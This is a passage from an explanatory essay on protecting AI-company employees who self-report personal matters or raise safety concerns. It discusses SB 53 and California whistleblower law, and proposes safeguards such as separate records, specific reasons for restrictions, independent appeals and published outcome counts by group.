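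If she can show that her warning contributed to her removal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If it had restricted her access in March because of the debt, its reason would look independent of the warning. But it acted only after she went to the board, and nothing about the debt had changed, so the company would have a much harder time proving that it would have removed her anyway.

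| Situation | Main protection | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher reports a catastrophic risk | SB 53 | The company may cite an earlier self-report as an independent reason |
| An engineer in any role tells a manager about a suspected breach of the law | California's general whistleblower law | Weak security is not always illegal |
| An employee discloses a debt and raises no concern | The company's own promises | The company may restrict access or, in most US jobs, dismiss the employee |
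| An employee discloses relatives in China | Laws against discrimination by national origin | A restriction based on a particular contact may be lawful |

Company policies fill only part of this gap. OpenAI's published policy forbids retaliation against people who use it but leaves unclear whether managers may later reopen a personal disclosure.

### Safeguards that staff could check

The most useful safeguard would be a promise that, once the company has decided what to do about a self-report, it will not reopen the matter unless the facts change. A later complaint about the company would not count as a change. The company could look again at the researcher's debt if it doubled, but not because she wrote to the board. Like the right to an appeal, this promise belongs in employment contracts.

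Storing self-reports separately from safety concerns would make the limit easier to keep. People who investigate safety concerns do not need to know whether the person who raised one has debts or a brother abroad, so the company could keep self-reports where investigators cannot search them. Likewise, a security officer who decides on someone's access should not see a list of who has complained. If a case involves both kinds of record, for instance because the concern is about the security team, an outside lawyer could handle both.

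When a company places a restriction on an employee, it should tell her what fact led to it, when the company learned of that fact, and who else in the same role is subject to the same measure. A specific statement, such as "You reported on 3 May that an official had asked your brother about your work," lets her correct an error, while "security concerns" does not. If the company is following a government order, it should say so. It may have to withhold the details of a live investigation for a time, but it could let a reviewer see them and set a date for telling her.

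An appeal can reassure critics only if the person deciding it does not report to anyone they have criticised. A company could use a retired judge or an arbitrator whom staff helped choose. Appeals by foreign employees should also be quick, because winning after four months is little use to someone who had to leave the country after two. The company could keep these employees employed until the decision, with restricted access if necessary.

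Finally, the company could publish counts of outcomes by group. Suppose over three years 50 employees with relatives in China and 50 with relatives in other foreign countries report ordinary family visits, and the company restricts ten of the first group and one of the second. The gap might have a good explanation, such as different roles, but the company would have to find it. Comparing all self-reports would be less informative, since one group may have reported more serious matters. The company could publish similar counts for people who disclosed something personal and later raised a concern. If it restricted four out of ten of them, but one in ten of other self-reporters, an outsider should read those four files.

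The numbers for each group will be small, and colleagues might guess whose reports they describe. The company could publish totals covering several years and give the details only to an outside reviewer. Employees should be allowed to withhold their origin, and those who decide on access should not see the answers. The company should publish the number of reports from each group as well as their outcomes, because a group that has stopped reporting will have no bad outcomes to count.
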